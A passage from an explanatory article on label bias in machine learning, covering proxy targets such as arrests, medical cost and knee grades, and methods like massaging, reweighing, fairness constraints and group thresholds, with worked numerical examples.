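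Their first experiment treated the incomes in the Adult data as a biased measure of some other quality, such as skill. To create "true" labels, they relabelled randomly chosen women with low recorded incomes as skilled until the rate for women matched the rate for men. The models started with 10 labelled people and gained one at a time, up to 200. Under one of the fairness methods, the gap in accuracy between men and women shrank as labels were added if the researchers scored the model against recorded incomes, but grew if they scored it against the "true" labels.

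The recorded labels also made men look like the disadvantaged group. About nine in ten women have a low recorded income, so a model can match their labels well by predicting a low income for nearly all of them. Adaptive sampling would therefore collect more data about men.

This simulation makes most skilled women hard to identify. Out of every 100 women, roughly 10 have a high recorded income and another 23 or so count as skilled despite a low one. The researchers chose those 23 at random, so their features look like those of other women with low incomes. Only about a quarter of all women with low incomes are skilled, so even a model trained on the true labels would probably reject most of the 23. The experiment is therefore good evidence that biased test labels can mislead a developer, but weaker evidence that the extra biased labels caused the growing gap.

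The second experiment used real labels for 1,471 tweets, each rated by about ten crowdworkers. For each tweet, Li and colleagues kept only the answer of the worker whose accuracy differed most between tweets in African American English and other tweets, which they describe as a worst case. The gold labels came from an earlier project that had told its workers to consider context. Again the gap seemed to close as the model received more labels, but it widened when measured against the gold labels. In both experiments, the example-selection method that looked fairest on the biased labels was the least fair on the better ones.

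The gold labels come from the collection of about 25,000 tweets in which Sap and colleagues found that annotators called tweets in the dialect offensive more often. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these labels may be biased, in which case the true gap could be larger than the one they measured.

### When an informative feature does harm

Developers usually give a model every feature they have, assuming that useful features will improve its predictions and useless ones will do no harm. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that this assumption can be wrong when the label is a proxy. Their main example is a model that uses people's neighbourhoods to predict arrests, when the court wants to know about crime.

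In a made-up case, two districts each have 100 residents, of whom 50 commit an offence every year and 50 never do. Police catch 80% of offenders in the first district and 20% in the second.

| | Heavily policed district | Lightly policed district |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested in year 1 | 40 | 10 |
| Not arrested in year 1 | 60 | 90 |
| Of those not arrested, share who offend in year 2 | 10 of 60 (17%) | 40 of 90 (44%) |
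| Of those not arrested, share arrested in year 2 | 8 of 60 (13%) | 8 of 90 (9%) |

A clean record is better evidence of innocence in a district where police catch most offenders than in one where they catch few. Among people with clean records, those in the heavily policed district are therefore less likely to offend but more likely to be arrested. A model trained on arrest data with district as a feature will wrongly rank them as the riskier group.

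Adding the district to a model that uses only past arrests makes it better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting offending. Given one person who is arrested in year 2 and one who isn't, the model with the district ranks them correctly 82% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 79% for the model without it. For offending, adding the district lowers the figure from 75% to 68%. A developer who tested both models on arrest data would therefore choose the one that is worse at predicting offending.

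Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version of this. Take a full model and a smaller one that leaves out a feature, both trained on the proxy label, and define error as the average squared difference between the prediction and the truth. Then:

error of full model − error of smaller model ≥ −2 × average covariance between the full model's prediction and the truth

The covariance is calculated among people who are alike on the remaining features. If it is negative, the extra feature pushes predictions in the wrong direction, and the full model must have the larger error. For a single feature that enters the model as a linear term, this means that leaving it out reduces the error if, among people who are otherwise alike, the feature rises with the proxy and falls with the truth, or the reverse. If the label differs from the truth only by independent random noise, the usual advice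 holds and more features generally help.

The difficulty is that a developer can check how a feature relates to the proxy but not how it relates to the truth. The researchers illustrated this with records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large US county. The records showed later arrests but not later crimes, so the researchers simulated the crimes under a range of assumptions. Leaving out the neighbourhood improved predictions of crime if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than similar people elsewhere, and worsened them if those people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. Developers can't tell from the arrest data which assumption is right.

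Zanger-Tishler and colleagues got a firmer answer from health data, because these include a measure of illness. They trained two models to predict medical costs, using a synthetic version of the data from the health algorithm study. One model used 150 features, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details such as race. The smaller model found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it selected more Black patients, however many places the programme had. Both models predicted cost, but the smaller one had to base its predictions on patients' current health.

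*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* applies a similar idea to written applications. It replaces the usual text embeddings, whose numbers have no obvious meaning, with features that people can understand and that relate to the decision. Developers can then at least discuss whether a feature belongs in the model.

### Predicting illness instead of cost

Dropping features leaves the wrong target in place. Obermeyer's team, which had found that the health algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs, also tested the effect of changing the target. They trained three models in the same way, without race as a feature: one to predict total costs, one to predict avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays) and one to predict the number of active chronic conditions.

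The choice of target made a large difference to which patients scored highest. Black patients made up 14.1% of the 3% of patients with the highest risk scores when the model predicted total costs, and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. The model that predicted chronic conditions was worse at identifying expensive patients, as its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model. A hospital that mainly wants to save money might care about that difference, although extra care can't necessarily reduce the costs of high-cost patients.

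Doctors had the final say over who joined the programme, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with an expected 18.3% if doctors had picked at random among patients with the same scores. Enrolling the patients predicted to have the most chronic conditions would have raised the share to 29.2%.

The researchers then retrained the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%, according to the news site HealthExec. They measured bias by counting how many more chronic conditions Black patients had than white patients with the same risk score, according to NIHCM's *Research Insights*. An 84% reduction would shrink an excess of 100 conditions to 16.

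That is a large improvement, but we should expect some improvement because the new target included health and the test counted illnesses. Like the original study, the test leaves out undiagnosed illnesses.

Other medical targets have the same weakness. *Predictably unequal* (2020) gives the example of a model that uses past diagnoses to decide whom to screen for cancer. Doctors find more thyroid and breast cancers in affluent communities partly because they look harder there. The model would send more screening to those communities, which would produce more diagnoses and seem to confirm its predictions.

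A developer can compare possible targets before choosing one. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) compares them using a measure based on how easily a model learns from each group's data. Among high-risk patients, Black and white patients differed significantly on this measure when the target was cost, but not when it was chronic conditions. Among lower-risk patients, they differed with both targets. These results support choosing chronic conditions over cost, but they don't show that chronic conditions are free of bias.

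### Predicting pain instead of a radiologist's grade

A model can also be trained to predict something other than an expert's judgement. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Emma Pierson and others, which covered people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Radiologists grade the disease from X-rays on a scale of 0 to 4, which doctors developed decades ago with white British patients. Black patients in the study reported much more pain than others, and the grades explained little of the difference. The cause could have been outside the knee, such as stress, or something inside it that the scale missed.

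To find out, the researchers trained a neural network to predict each patient's reported pain from the X-ray. It also learned to predict the radiologists' grade and 18 other findings, but only to help it predict pain. An X-ray can't show stress, so if the network explained more of the difference than the grades did, something visible in the knee was probably responsible.

They tested the network on 1,295 patients whose X-rays were not used in training. On a 100-point scale, Black patients' pain was 10.6 points worse on average. The difference was 9.7 points among patients with the same grade from radiologists and 6.1 points among those with the same score from the network. The grades therefore accounted for 9% of the racial difference and the network's scores for 43%. The scores also accounted for more of the differences by income and education than the grades did.

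A network might achieve this by recognising a patient's race and predicting more pain for Black patients. This is plausible with medical images, since Ceccon and colleagues' model could identify patients' sex from chest X-rays almost perfectly. But the network also predicted pain better than the grades did within each racial group, so it had learned something about knees, though it may have used race as well.

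The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grades. Pain reports can also be wrong, but they have the advantage of coming from the patient, whereas the grade may leave out anything the scale's designers didn't know to look for.

The study also qualifies the finding that missing people matter little. When the researchers removed all Black patients from the training data, the network explained 2.3 times as much of the racial difference in pain as the grades did. With equally large but diverse training sets, it explained 4.9 times as much as the grades on average. Some causes of pain may be more common among Black patients, in which case a network can't learn them properly from other patients' data. Adding people helps when their data contain information that the rest lacks and their labels are sound.

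If surgeons used the network's score in place of the grade, and kept the number of knees classed as severely diseased the same, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for replacement would rise from 11% to 22%. Nobody has shown that the additional patients would benefit from surgery.

The old grade is still in use. The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Boosts Accuracy and Interobserver Agreement of Knee Osteoarthritis Grading* (2025) reports that several US insurers require a grade of 3 or 4 before they will pay for a knee replacement. It also describes AI that helps doctors assign that grade more consistently. *An explainable ResNet50-BiLSTM-attention framework with spatial token modeling and imbalance-aware learning* (2026) presents a newer model that is still built to predict the grade. Such models may reduce disagreement between radiologists, but they can't find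 causes of pain that the scale doesn't measure.

### When no better target exists

Obermeyer's team could switch to predicting illness because hospitals had recorded it, and Pierson's could switch to pain because somebody had asked patients about it. Courts, however, have no record of undetected crime. An employer could replace past hiring decisions with performance reviews or promotions, but managers' judgements shape those too, and reviews and promotions exist only for people the employer hired. Ceccon and colleagues advise developers to look for and compare several possible targets, which at least shows how much the results depend on the choice of target.

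If the true outcome is expensive but possible to measure, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring it for a small sample. The sample may be too small to train a model but large enough to show which features to leave out. In the policing example, if a confidential survey could reveal who had offended, interviewing 50 people with clean records from each district would probably be enough to show that those in the heavily policed district offend less. The difference is 28 percentage points, and the margin of error would be about 17 points.

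If nobody can measure the outcome, they recommend simulating it under a wide range of plausible assumptions, as they did for crime, and checking whether the same features perform best each time. They also advise caution with any feature that has no direct connection to the risk being predicted. Such features often add little to predictions of the true outcome and may let the model learn how an institution treats people.

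## How can labels be repaired or reweighted before training?

A developer who has no better target can still train on the existing labels after adjusting the data to compensate for their bias. Some methods make the groups' recorded success rates equal without identifying which labels are wrong. Others look for individual wrong labels and delete or replace them.

### Changing the labels of borderline cases

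*Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2012) describes three ways to equalise the recorded rates of favourable decisions between groups. Suppose an employer hired 30 of 50 male applicants and 10 of 50 female applicants. The hiring rates are 60% and 20%, a gap of 40 percentage points.

Their first method, massaging, closes the gap by changing labels. The number to change in each group is:

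M = gap × number of men × number of women / total = 0.4 × 50 × 50 / 100 = 10

The developer relabels 10 rejected women as hired and 10 hired men as rejected, which gives 20 hires in each group. The total stays at 40, which makes sense for a bank or university with a fixed number of places.

To choose which labels to change in massaging, the developer trains a model on the hiring record and uses it to score everyone. The developer then relabels the highest-scoring rejected women as hired and the lowest-scoring hired men as rejected. The model has learned from biased decisions, but if that bias lowers all women's scores equally, it doesn't affect which women are chosen, because their ranking stays the same. But if the employer was especially harsh on women from one college, the model will rank those women low and massaging will leave their rejections unchanged.

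Massaging doesn't necessarily make the labels more accurate. Suppose 30 people in each group were qualified and the employer hired only qualified people. The record then has 20 wrong labels, all for women. Massaging corrects at most 10 of these and creates 10 new errors among the men, so at least 20 labels are still wrong, though the errors may now be split equally between the groups. The record of hires would look the same if only 20 people in each group were qualified and the employer hired all 20 qualified men, 10 unqualified men and 10 of the qualified women. In that case, massaging could correct every error.

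### Reweighing

Reweighing leaves the labels alone and changes how much each example counts in training. Every combination of group and label gets its own weight:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

The fraction's numerator is the share of people who would have that combination of sex and hiring outcome if the two were unrelated, and its denominator is the share who actually have it.

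| | People | Calculation | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired men | 30 | 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.3 | 0.67 | 20 |
| Rejected men | 20 | 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.2 | 1.5 | 30 |
| Hired women | 10 | 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.1 | 2 | 20 |
| Rejected women | 40 | 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.75 | 30 |

The weighted hiring rate is now 20 out of 50, or 40%, for both men and women. During training, an error on a hired woman counts three times as much as an error on a hired man.

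Reweighing leaves every label unchanged. A qualified woman whom the employer wrongly rejected still counts as a negative example, but with a weight of 0.75. The weights can still change a model's decisions. Suppose again that 30 women were qualified, and that the applications show who is qualified and who is a woman. The employer hired 10 of the 30, so the model would normally give a qualified woman a 33% chance of being hired. With the weights, the 10 hired women count as 20 and the 20 rejected ones count as 15, which raises her chance to 20/35, or 57%. A model that accepts anyone above 50% would now accept her. It would still rate her below an equally qualified man, because the employer hired all of the qualified men.

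Reweighing is easy to apply, and the open-source toolkit AIF360 includes it. But the weights can become very large when a group has few favourable labels. If the employer had hired only two women, each would have a weight of 8, and the model might learn quirks of their CVs. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, studied training data with the wrong proportions of each group and showed that, when data are limited, weights that partly correct the proportions work better than weights that fully correct them. Their result doesn't cover wrong labels, but the danger of relying on a few heavily weighted examples is similar.

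### Resampling

Some training programs can't use weights, so Kamiran and Calders also proposed duplicating and removing examples until each combination of sex and outcome has the number of examples that weighting would give it. In the hiring data, this means removing 10 hired men and 10 rejected women, and duplicating 10 rejected men and 10 hired women. Uniform sampling chooses these examples at random. Preferential sampling chooses borderline cases, on the theory that discrimination is most likely to have changed the outcome in those. It therefore removes the rejected women with the highest scores, who may well be the ones the employer rejected unfairly.

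Kamiran and Calders tested their methods on the Adult data. A decision tree trained on the original data predicted high incomes 16.5 percentage points more often for men than for women. Deleting the sex column made no real difference. Preferential sampling cut the gap to 3.3 points, while accuracy fell only from 86.1% to 84.3%. Massaging and preferential sampling generally gave a better balance of accuracy and equality than reweighing and uniform sampling.

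They measured accuracy against the original labels, so some of the apparent loss may be an improvement. They proved that if a model copies the record perfectly, closing the gap without changing the number of hires must lower its accuracy by:

2 × share of men × share of women × gap

For the employer, this is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 40, or 20 percentage points. If the record was wrong about those 20 people, the model that scores as less accurate against it is the better one. Kamiran and Calders admitted that insisting on accuracy is debatable when the labels come from a biased process, but they insisted on it because any alternative would require assumptions about whose labels were wrong.

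### Adding and deleting real records

Scarone, Viola and colleagues, in *A Principled Approach for Data Bias Mitigation*, object to changing people's records, and correct the data by adding or deleting real ones. They first measure what they call Uniform Bias:

Uniform Bias = 1 − (group's rate of a label / overall rate of that label)

For women in the hiring example, this is 1 − 20%/40% = 0.5, so they received half as many jobs as they would have at the overall rate. For men it is −0.5. The measure also works for labels with more than two values and for combinations of attributes. In the Adult data, Scarone found a value of 0.70 for high incomes among non-white women. Analysing sex or race alone would understate this disparity.

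Uniform Bias depends on a group's size as well as on the difference in outcomes between groups. Scarone and colleagues give an example in which an employer hires 20% of women and 80% of men. If 995 of 1,000 applicants are women, their Uniform Bias is about 0.015, but if only five are women, it is about 0.75. They consider this an advantage over comparing the two hiring rates directly, because it shows how far a group is from its expected number of jobs. But women are hired at a quarter of the men's rate in both cases, and a reader who sees a value near zero could miss that.

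"Unbiased" here means that every group has the same rate of each label as the whole dataset. This is demographic parity applied to the labels, and it does not measure whether they are correct. A dataset with a lot of label bias can meet this definition, and one with no label bias can fail it because the groups really differ.

Scarone and colleagues proved that adding the number of records given by their formula makes the rates the same in every group, apart from small rounding errors with known limits. The overall label rates also stay the same, apart from rounding. In the hiring example, the formula adds records for 16 hired women and 25 rejected men, which brings both groups' hiring rates to about 40%. All 40 rejected women remain in the data as negative examples, including any whom the employer wrongly rejected.

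Allowing small rounding errors greatly reduces the number of records that must be added. For the COMPAS dataset, which has 60,798 records, an exact solution required adding 182,394 records, while an approximate one required 11,621. Deleting some records can reduce the additions further. In Scarone's example from the Adult data, bringing every group close to the overall rates took 4,201 additions, but only 1,599 if the developer also deleted 1,059 records of men with high incomes. Deletion needs limits, because when Scarone set the program to make the final dataset as small as possible, it cut one dataset to 24 records, and the accuracy of models trained on it collapsed.

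Scarone and colleagues report that corrected data did not significantly reduce the performance of six kinds of model, and improved it on COMPAS. But they split each corrected dataset into training and test parts, so models trained on corrected data were also tested on it. Kamiran and Calders made a fairer comparison by using unaltered test data. Another problem is that the extra records of the 16 hired women would have to come from another employer or another year. If another employer had different standards, a model might learn the difference between the employers.

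### Deleting suspect labels or asking people to check them

Methods that find individual wrong labels, such as Confident Learning and DeCoLe, leave the developer to decide what to do with those labels. Li and colleagues (2025) suggest either deleting the suspect examples or sending them to experts for relabelling. They also point out that equalising methods don't improve the data itself, which matters to an organisation that uses one dataset for many purposes.

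Deletion takes little work, but it removes qualified members of the group that the employer treated badly. The table compares the methods on the hiring data, assuming that 30 people in each group were qualified. It also assumes, in the methods' favour, that massaging and preferential sampling pick only qualified women, that the added women are qualified, and that the developer finds exactly the 20 wrong labels to delete or correct.

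| | Recorded hiring rate, men | Recorded hiring rate, women | Qualified men labelled "hired" | Qualified women labelled "hired" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original record | 60% | 20% | 100% | 33% |
| Massaging | 40% | 40% | 67% | 67% |
| Reweighing | 40% | 40% | 100% | 57% |
| Preferential sampling | 40% | 40% | 100% | 67% |
| Adding records | 40% | 39% | 100% | 57% |
| Deleting the 20 wrong labels | 60% | 33% | 100% | 100% |
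| Correcting the 20 wrong labels | 60% | 60% | 100% | 100% |

After deletion every remaining label is correct, but only 33% of the women in the data are qualified, when the true figure is 60%. A model could still score women lower whenever an application is hard to judge. *Mitigating Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2023) describes reweighting the remaining examples before retraining. Counting each hired woman three times would restore the 60% rate, but it would make the model rely heavily on those 10 women.

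Relabelling keeps those people in the data but takes more work, because better labels often need more effort per example. Li and colleagues, for example, collected eight answers per post instead of one for their gold hate speech labels. Relabelling 10,000 posts this way would take 80,000 answers, whereas relabelling only 1,000 suspect posts would take 8,000. Detection methods therefore reduce the work of careful relabelling, provided that they flag the right posts.

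New labellers may also share the old bias. If an employer sends the 20 wrongly rejected applications to reviewers who reject 40% of qualified women, the reviewers will correct 12 and confirm the other 8. The confirmed errors then look more trustworthy. The employer should at least hide the original decisions from reviewers so that they don't anchor on them. It could also have them review some applications whose merits are already known, to measure their error rates for men and women before trusting their corrections. Sometimes nobody can relabel an example properly because the file leaves out what the original interviewer saw.

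A program can also replace suspect labels automatically, which avoids the cost of reviewers. *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (2023) proposes treating discrimination as noise that such programs can remove, and tests the idea by adding simulated discrimination to data. But like the detection methods, these programs rely on the biased record, so they are likely to miss consistent prejudice.

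### Should the groups have equal rates?

Massaging, reweighing, resampling and Scarone's standard correction all aim for equal rates of positive labels across groups. This makes sense as a repair of wrong labels only if the groups don't differ in what the labels are meant to measure, for example if men and women are equally likely to be qualified.

It is sometimes reasonable to assume that a difference in label rates between groups comes from how the labels were assigned. Kamiran and Calders describe a survey in which different researchers visit different hospitals and record whether patients are anxious. If one researcher diagnoses anxiety more readily than the others, that researcher's patients will seem more anxious. The difference is more likely to come from the researchers than from the patients, so equalising the rates uses knowledge about how the labels arose. The same argument applies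 to an employer with a known history of favouring men, when there is no evidence that male applicants were better.

In other cases the assumption is false. Li and colleagues note that some diseases are more common in certain groups, and that hate speech may target some groups more than others. Suppose a disease affects 100 of 1,000 people in group A and 50 of 1,000 in group B, and every diagnosis is correct. Massaging would relabel 25 sick people in A as healthy and 25 healthy people in B as sick. The flip rate f for sick people would rise from zero to 25% in A and stay at zero in B. Equalising correct labels creates label bias, in this case against the group with more illness.

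Equal rates may be the right goal even if the groups differ. Kamiran and Calders cite a 2011 ruling by the European Court of Justice that insurers could no longer charge women less than men, despite evidence that male drivers have more accidents. A society may have good reasons to share costs or opportunities this way, but that doesn't show that the accident records are wrong, and it would be a poor reason to change a diagnosis.

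Scarone and colleagues let an expert set a different target rate of positive labels for each group, so developers aren't limited to equal rates or the recorded ones. As AIhub's *A principled approach for data bias mitigation* (2026) explains, the expert may judge that a difference between groups reflects a genuine pattern in society. The target expresses that assumption as a number others can challenge, although the expert may have little evidence for it. Gold labels for a random sample of each group would provide some evidence.

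Kamiran and Calders themselves concluded that requiring equal rates is often "too strong", and suggested allowing differences that a legitimate feature explains. An insurer could turn away more men than women if more men had caused several accidents, as long as it treated men and women with the same accident history alike. This works if the feature is a fair measure. If a court used past arrests to explain a difference in risk between two neighbourhoods, it would reintroduce the effects of heavier policing.

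## What can be corrected during and after training?

Developers can also correct for bias without changing the biased data. During training, they can change how they measure the model's fit to the data, and after training, they can change the rule that turns its scores into decisions. They can do this without finding the individual wrong labels, but they have to assume something about how the errors arose.

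### Training under a fairness constraint

Ordinary training looks for the model with the fewest errors against the recorded labels. A fairness constraint limits this search to models for which a chosen rate differs between the two groups by no more than a set tolerance, say 2 percentage points. An equal opportunity constraint applies this limit to the true positive rate, which the training program also has to calculate from the recorded labels.

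A fairness constraint normally reduces accuracy because it rules out some models. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that it can increase accuracy when the labels are biased.

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants, 50 with strong CVs and 50 with weak ones. In both groups, 40 of the applicants with strong CVs and 10 of those with weak ones are truly qualified. Staff record group A correctly but wrongly record a random half of the qualified applicants in B as unqualified, so B's records list only 20 applicants with strong CVs and 5 with weak ones as qualified.

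| | Ordinary training | Equal opportunity constraint | Rejecting everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the model approves | Strong CVs in A | Strong CVs in A and B | Nobody |
| Recorded true positive rate, A and B | 80% and 0% | 80% and 80% | 0% and 0% |
| Errors against the record | 45 | 55 | 75 |
| Errors against the truth | 70 | 40 | 100 |

Most of the strong applicants in B have a negative label, so ordinary training produces a model that rejects everyone in B. Under the constraint, the model can do this only if it also rejects everyone in A, where the labels are sound and rejecting everyone would add 30 errors. Of the remaining options, approving strong CVs in both groups makes the fewest errors on the training labels, and it is also the best rule for the true labels.

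The general proof has three steps:

1. The best model satisfies the constraint even on the biased data. Random flips reduce the number of recorded positives in B, but those that remain are a fair sample of the qualified people, so the true positive rate comes out right (20 of 25 here, and 40 of 50 in truth).
2. Take any other model that satisfies the constraint. Without adding recorded errors, one can change it until it differs from the best model in only one way, by rejecting some strong applicants or by approving some weak ones, and to the same extent in both groups.
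3. As that difference grows, the number of recorded errors changes in a straight line. The minimum is therefore at one end of the line, which means the best model, rejecting everyone or approving everyone.

Two conditions make sure that the best model wins. Let r be group B's share of the population and d the share of people whose true label differs from the best possible prediction (20% in the example). The theorem also allows for people missing from the data, so let q and u be the shares of B's qualified and unqualified members who remain in it. Then:

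(1 − r)(1 − 2d) + r[(1 − d)(1 − 2f)q − d × u] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2d) + r[(1 − d)u − d(1 − 2f)q] > 0

The first condition means that the best model makes fewer recorded errors than rejecting everyone would, and the second means that it makes fewer than approving everyone would. If nobody is missing, the second always holds and the first simplifies to 2 × r × f × (1 − d) < 1 − 2d. With two equal groups and d = 20%, the constraint works as long as staff wrongly fail less than 75% of B's qualified members. If B is a third of the population, it works for any f.

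In the earlier hiring example, a model met equal opportunity when measured against the recorded decisions but still rejected ten qualified people. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because that model copied each individual mistake.

### Where the theorem breaks

In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2023) proved that Blum and Stangl's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, and extended the result to populations in which some people are harder to predict than others. They also found conditions under which demographic parity, which Blum and Stangl had dismissed, recovers the best model. When flipped labels are the only problem, the condition is the same as for equal opportunity.

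Equalized odds doesn't work. In the example, the best model approves 10 of the 50 people in A with a negative label, but 30 of the 75 in B, because many of those 75 are qualified despite their label. The recorded false positive rates are 20% and 40%, and equalized odds requires them to be equal, so it excludes the best model.

The theorem assumes that both groups have the same share of qualified people and that the features predict equally well in each. If CVs are less informative about members of B, the best model has unequal true positive rates even on perfect labels, and the constraint excludes it. The theorem also assumes that labelling mistakes are random. If staff fail everyone from a certain school, a model that rejects the school's graduates makes fewer recorded errors without lowering its recorded true positive rate, so the constraint doesn't exclude it.

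Bias can also build up when data pass through the same biased process repeatedly, a case Sharma and Deshpande studied. By the simplified condition, with equal groups and d at 20%, if each round flips a fifth of B's remaining positive labels, the constraint can still correct the bias after six rounds. It fails in the seventh, when f, the total share flipped, reaches 79%.

The direction of the mistakes matters too. Wang and colleagues flipped 30% of women's labels in the Adult data, in both directions, and left men's labels alone. An equal opportunity constraint then cut accuracy from 80% to 73% for men and from 92% to 88% for women. Women's recorded positives now included many women whose true label was negative, so their recorded true positive rate was a blend of their real true and false positive rates. The model matched that blend to the men's rate by treating positives and negatives more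 alike, which raised its false positive rate among men from 47% to 84%.

### Correcting the loss for known flip rates

If a developer knows f and e for each group, the training program can allow for them directly. The loss is the penalty for a prediction that doesn't fit the label. Write L₊ for the penalty if the person is truly positive and L₋ for the penalty if truly negative. Wang and colleagues replace them with:

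loss for a recorded positive = [(1 − e) × L₊ − f × L₋] / (1 − e − f)

loss for a recorded negative = [(1 − f) × L₋ − e × L₊] / (1 − e − f)

Averaged over the random flips, these corrected losses equal the loss that the true labels would have given. Suppose 100 people in one group have the same CV, and 60 of them are qualified. Staff missed a fifth of those 60, so the record shows 48. If each mistake adds one point to the loss, ordinary training gives a loss of 52 for approving all 100 and 48 for rejecting them, so the model rejects them. With f at 0.2 and e at 0, the correction changes the loss for each recorded positive to −0.25 if the model approves and 1.25 if it rejects, and leaves the loss for recorded negatives unchanged. The total loss is then 52 − 12 = 40 for approving all 100 and 60 for rejecting them, which are the true numbers of mistakes.

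Wang and colleagues also correct the fairness constraint, using their formula for the actual true positive rate. This correction is less reliable. Suppose a group of 100 people has 50 qualified members, staff wrongly failed 10 of those 50 at random, and a model approves only the 50 who are qualified. The formula gives a true positive rate of 83%, but the actual rate is 100%. Sharma and Deshpande's version, which treats the recorded rate as a blend of the true rates, gives the correct answer in this case.

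Even so, the method often helped in tests with artificially flipped labels. On the Adult data, the largest gap in error rates between men and women fell from 8.4 points to 1.5 with the correct flip rates, and to 1.4 with rates estimated by running Confident Learning within each group. Accuracy rose from 76% to 81% with the correct rates but didn't improve with the estimated ones. On the German credit data, which cover only 1,000 people, the gap grew from 2.7 points to nearly 12. A variant that needs only the sum of f and e brought that gap to zero, with an accuracy of 70%. A model that called everybody a good risk would match both figures, because 70% of the people in the data are good risks.

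Correcting labels that are already sound can make a model worse. When Wang and colleagues ran the method on the unaltered Adult data with estimated flip rates, accuracy fell from 84% to 77% and the gap rose from 0.5 to 3.5 points. These figures treat the recorded incomes as correct, which is reasonable if the aim is to predict income.

### Inferring weights from an assumed unbiased truth

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, correct biased labels without needing flip rates. They assume that the true labels satisfy some fairness measure, such as demographic parity, and that the labeller tried to be accurate, so the biased labels are as close to the true ones as the amount of bias allows. Under these assumptions, training on the biased labels with the correct weight for each example is equivalent to training on the true labels, apart from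 a shift in how much each type of person counts.

The program finds the weights by trial and error:

1. Train a model with equal weights.
2. Compare its approval rate for the group with the overall rate.
3. If the group's rate is too low, give more weight to the group's positive examples and less to its negative ones.
4. Retrain, and repeat.

Reweighing calculates its weights once from the recorded labels, whereas this method keeps adjusting them until the model's own decisions are equal.

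To test it, Jiang and Nachum took images of handwritten digits and changed a random 20% of the training labels to "2". Ordinary training gave 88.2% accuracy on the true labels, their method gave 96.2%, and training on correct labels gave 97.9%. But they had given the program the share of digits that should be twos, which was 10%. Nobody can supply the corresponding figure for the share of women in a pool of applicants who are qualified. They also ran the method on five standard fairness datasets, where it often produced the smallest gaps between groups, but they scored those results against the recorded labels.

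The method also assumes a particular kind of labelling bias. For demographic parity, the bias multiplies the odds of a positive label by the same factor for everyone in the group. If it halves them, a candidate with a 90% chance of being qualified has an 82% chance of being labelled qualified, and one with a 50% chance has a 33% chance. Such a labeller wrongly labels borderline candidates as unqualified much more often than strong ones. This pattern may be realistic, but the corrected loss and Blum and Stangl's theorem assume random flips instead, and a developer can't easily tell which kind of labeller produced the data.

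### Setting a threshold for each group

Many models output a score, and a threshold turns it into a decision. Hardt and colleagues proposed leaving the model as it is and choosing a separate threshold for each group. Suppose an employer approves everyone who scores 70 or more. In group A, 40 of the 50 qualified people reach that score, but in group B only 30 of the 50 qualified people do. If the employer lowers B's threshold to 60 and this approves another 10 qualified people, the true positive rate, which is the share of qualified people approved, is 80% in both groups.

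Equalized odds is harder to achieve, because one threshold per group may not equalise both error rates. The employer may have to use two thresholds within a group and decide by lottery for applicants who score between them. Either way, the employer needs to know each applicant's group, and laws in some places restrict treating applicants with equal scores differently.

The thresholds also depend on labels. Suppose that thresholds of 70 and 60 also let through 10 of the 50 unqualified people in each group. The table shows what an analyst would measure if staff had made random mistakes in the labels.

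| | True rates, A and B | 10 qualified people in B recorded as unqualified | 10 unqualified people in A recorded as qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share approved | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% |
| True positive rate | 80% and 80% | 80% and 80% | 70% and 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% and 20% | 20% and 30% | 20% and 20% |

Neither kind of mistake affects demographic parity, because it doesn't use labels. Equal true positive rates are still a reliable test under the first kind but not the second, while equal false positive rates are reliable only under the second. In the middle column, an employer who equalised false positive rates would conclude that group B was getting through too easily and raise its threshold, further disadvantaging the group that staff had already treated unfairly.

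Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, proved this pattern in general and tested it on three datasets. On credit scores, they lowered the recorded repayment rates of Black borrowers. Thresholds set to satisfy demographic parity or equalize true positive rates still met their own criterion on the true data, but the gap in false positive rates rose from under 1 percentage point to about 4. Results on the Adult and German datasets were mostly consistent with this. Errors in the features were more damaging and led to violations of most of the criteria.

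Lenders can meet the criterion and still make wrong decisions. In the study, lenders who used biased labels set higher thresholds for both groups, because borrowers in one group looked less likely to repay and the constraint tied decisions about the other group to decisions about them. As a result, they turned away good customers of both races equally. This problem doesn't arise in Blum and Stangl's example because its applicants are either strong or weak, so the threshold can move some way without changing any decisions. Credit scores vary smoothly, so every move changes the decision for someone. Still, Black borrowers would have fared worse without the constraint, since an unconstrained lender would have excluded them entirely even at fairly low levels of bias.

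*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) reports simulations with several kinds of bias. Adjusting scores after training worked against most of them, often without loss of accuracy, but not when the label itself was mismeasured. According to *ProbLog4Fairness*, the simulation uses equivalent mathematics for a mismeasured label and for one that accurately records a past injustice. The results for these two cases differ, presumably because different labels are treated as correct when the model is evaluated.

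### What the developer has to know

| Method | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|
| Equal opportunity constraint | Equally qualified and equally predictable groups; random mistakes that only take favourable labels away from one group |
| Corrected loss | Both flip rates for every group; mistakes that are random within the group |
| Inferred weights | True labels that satisfy the chosen fairness measure; a labeller who errs mostly on borderline cases |
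| Group thresholds | Labels whose errors don't distort the rate in question; each person's group at the time of the decision |

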